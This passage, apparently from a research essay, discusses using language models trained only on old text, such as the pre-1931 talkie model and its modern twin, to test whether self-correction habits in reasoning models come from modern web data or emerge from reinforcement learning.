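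In a transplant, researchers fine-tune a habit into a model before reinforcement learning. This takes less compute than pretraining a new model and can show whether reward preserves or removes the habit, but it can't show how other models acquired it. Using an older base model can rule out copying from recent reasoning models, but the model could still have copied the habit from people.

The most extreme version of that idea is to train a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens and built a test of 2,344 events to check it for knowledge from after its cutoff. An individual researcher could train a much smaller model. *Can Language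 Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) estimates that training its model on books from 1880 to 1914 would have cost $1,440 on commercial cloud computers.

If the date filter works, such a model can't have learned to reflect from DeepSeek-R1's outputs or a programming forum. It may still have learned from textbooks, letters and court judgments in which people corrected themselves. Date filters can also let some later text through. Talkie, for example, learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War.

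Talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* release page offers a modern twin of talkie, with the same architecture and training compute, for controlled comparisons. The two models perform similarly on basic numeracy, so researchers could give both the same arithmetic problems, planted errors and outcome reward. If both learned to repair mistakes equally well, modern web text would not be necessary for the habit. If only the twin did, the cause would be less clear, because talkie's text also contains many scanning errors. In a controlled test, Levine and colleagues found that training on uncorrected scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions.

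Talkie could also be useful for studying unfamiliar tools. Models trained on pre-1931 text solved a few programming problems when given examples of Python functions in the prompt and 100 attempts per problem. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. An interpreter would be new to such a model, but the model would still have some chance of writing a working call.

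Later training must also be free of modern reasoning. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge when they trained talkie to follow instructions, and an earlier version emerged from that stage "speaking in listicles". An experiment on self-correction should therefore start from the base model and check answers with a rule. Reinforcement learning on such models is already possible. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model pretrained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then trained to reason about experiments that contradict the physics of its time. Between these stages, it had further pretraining on physics texts and supervised fine-tuning, so anyone using it to study where reasoning habits come from would also have to search those texts for corrections.
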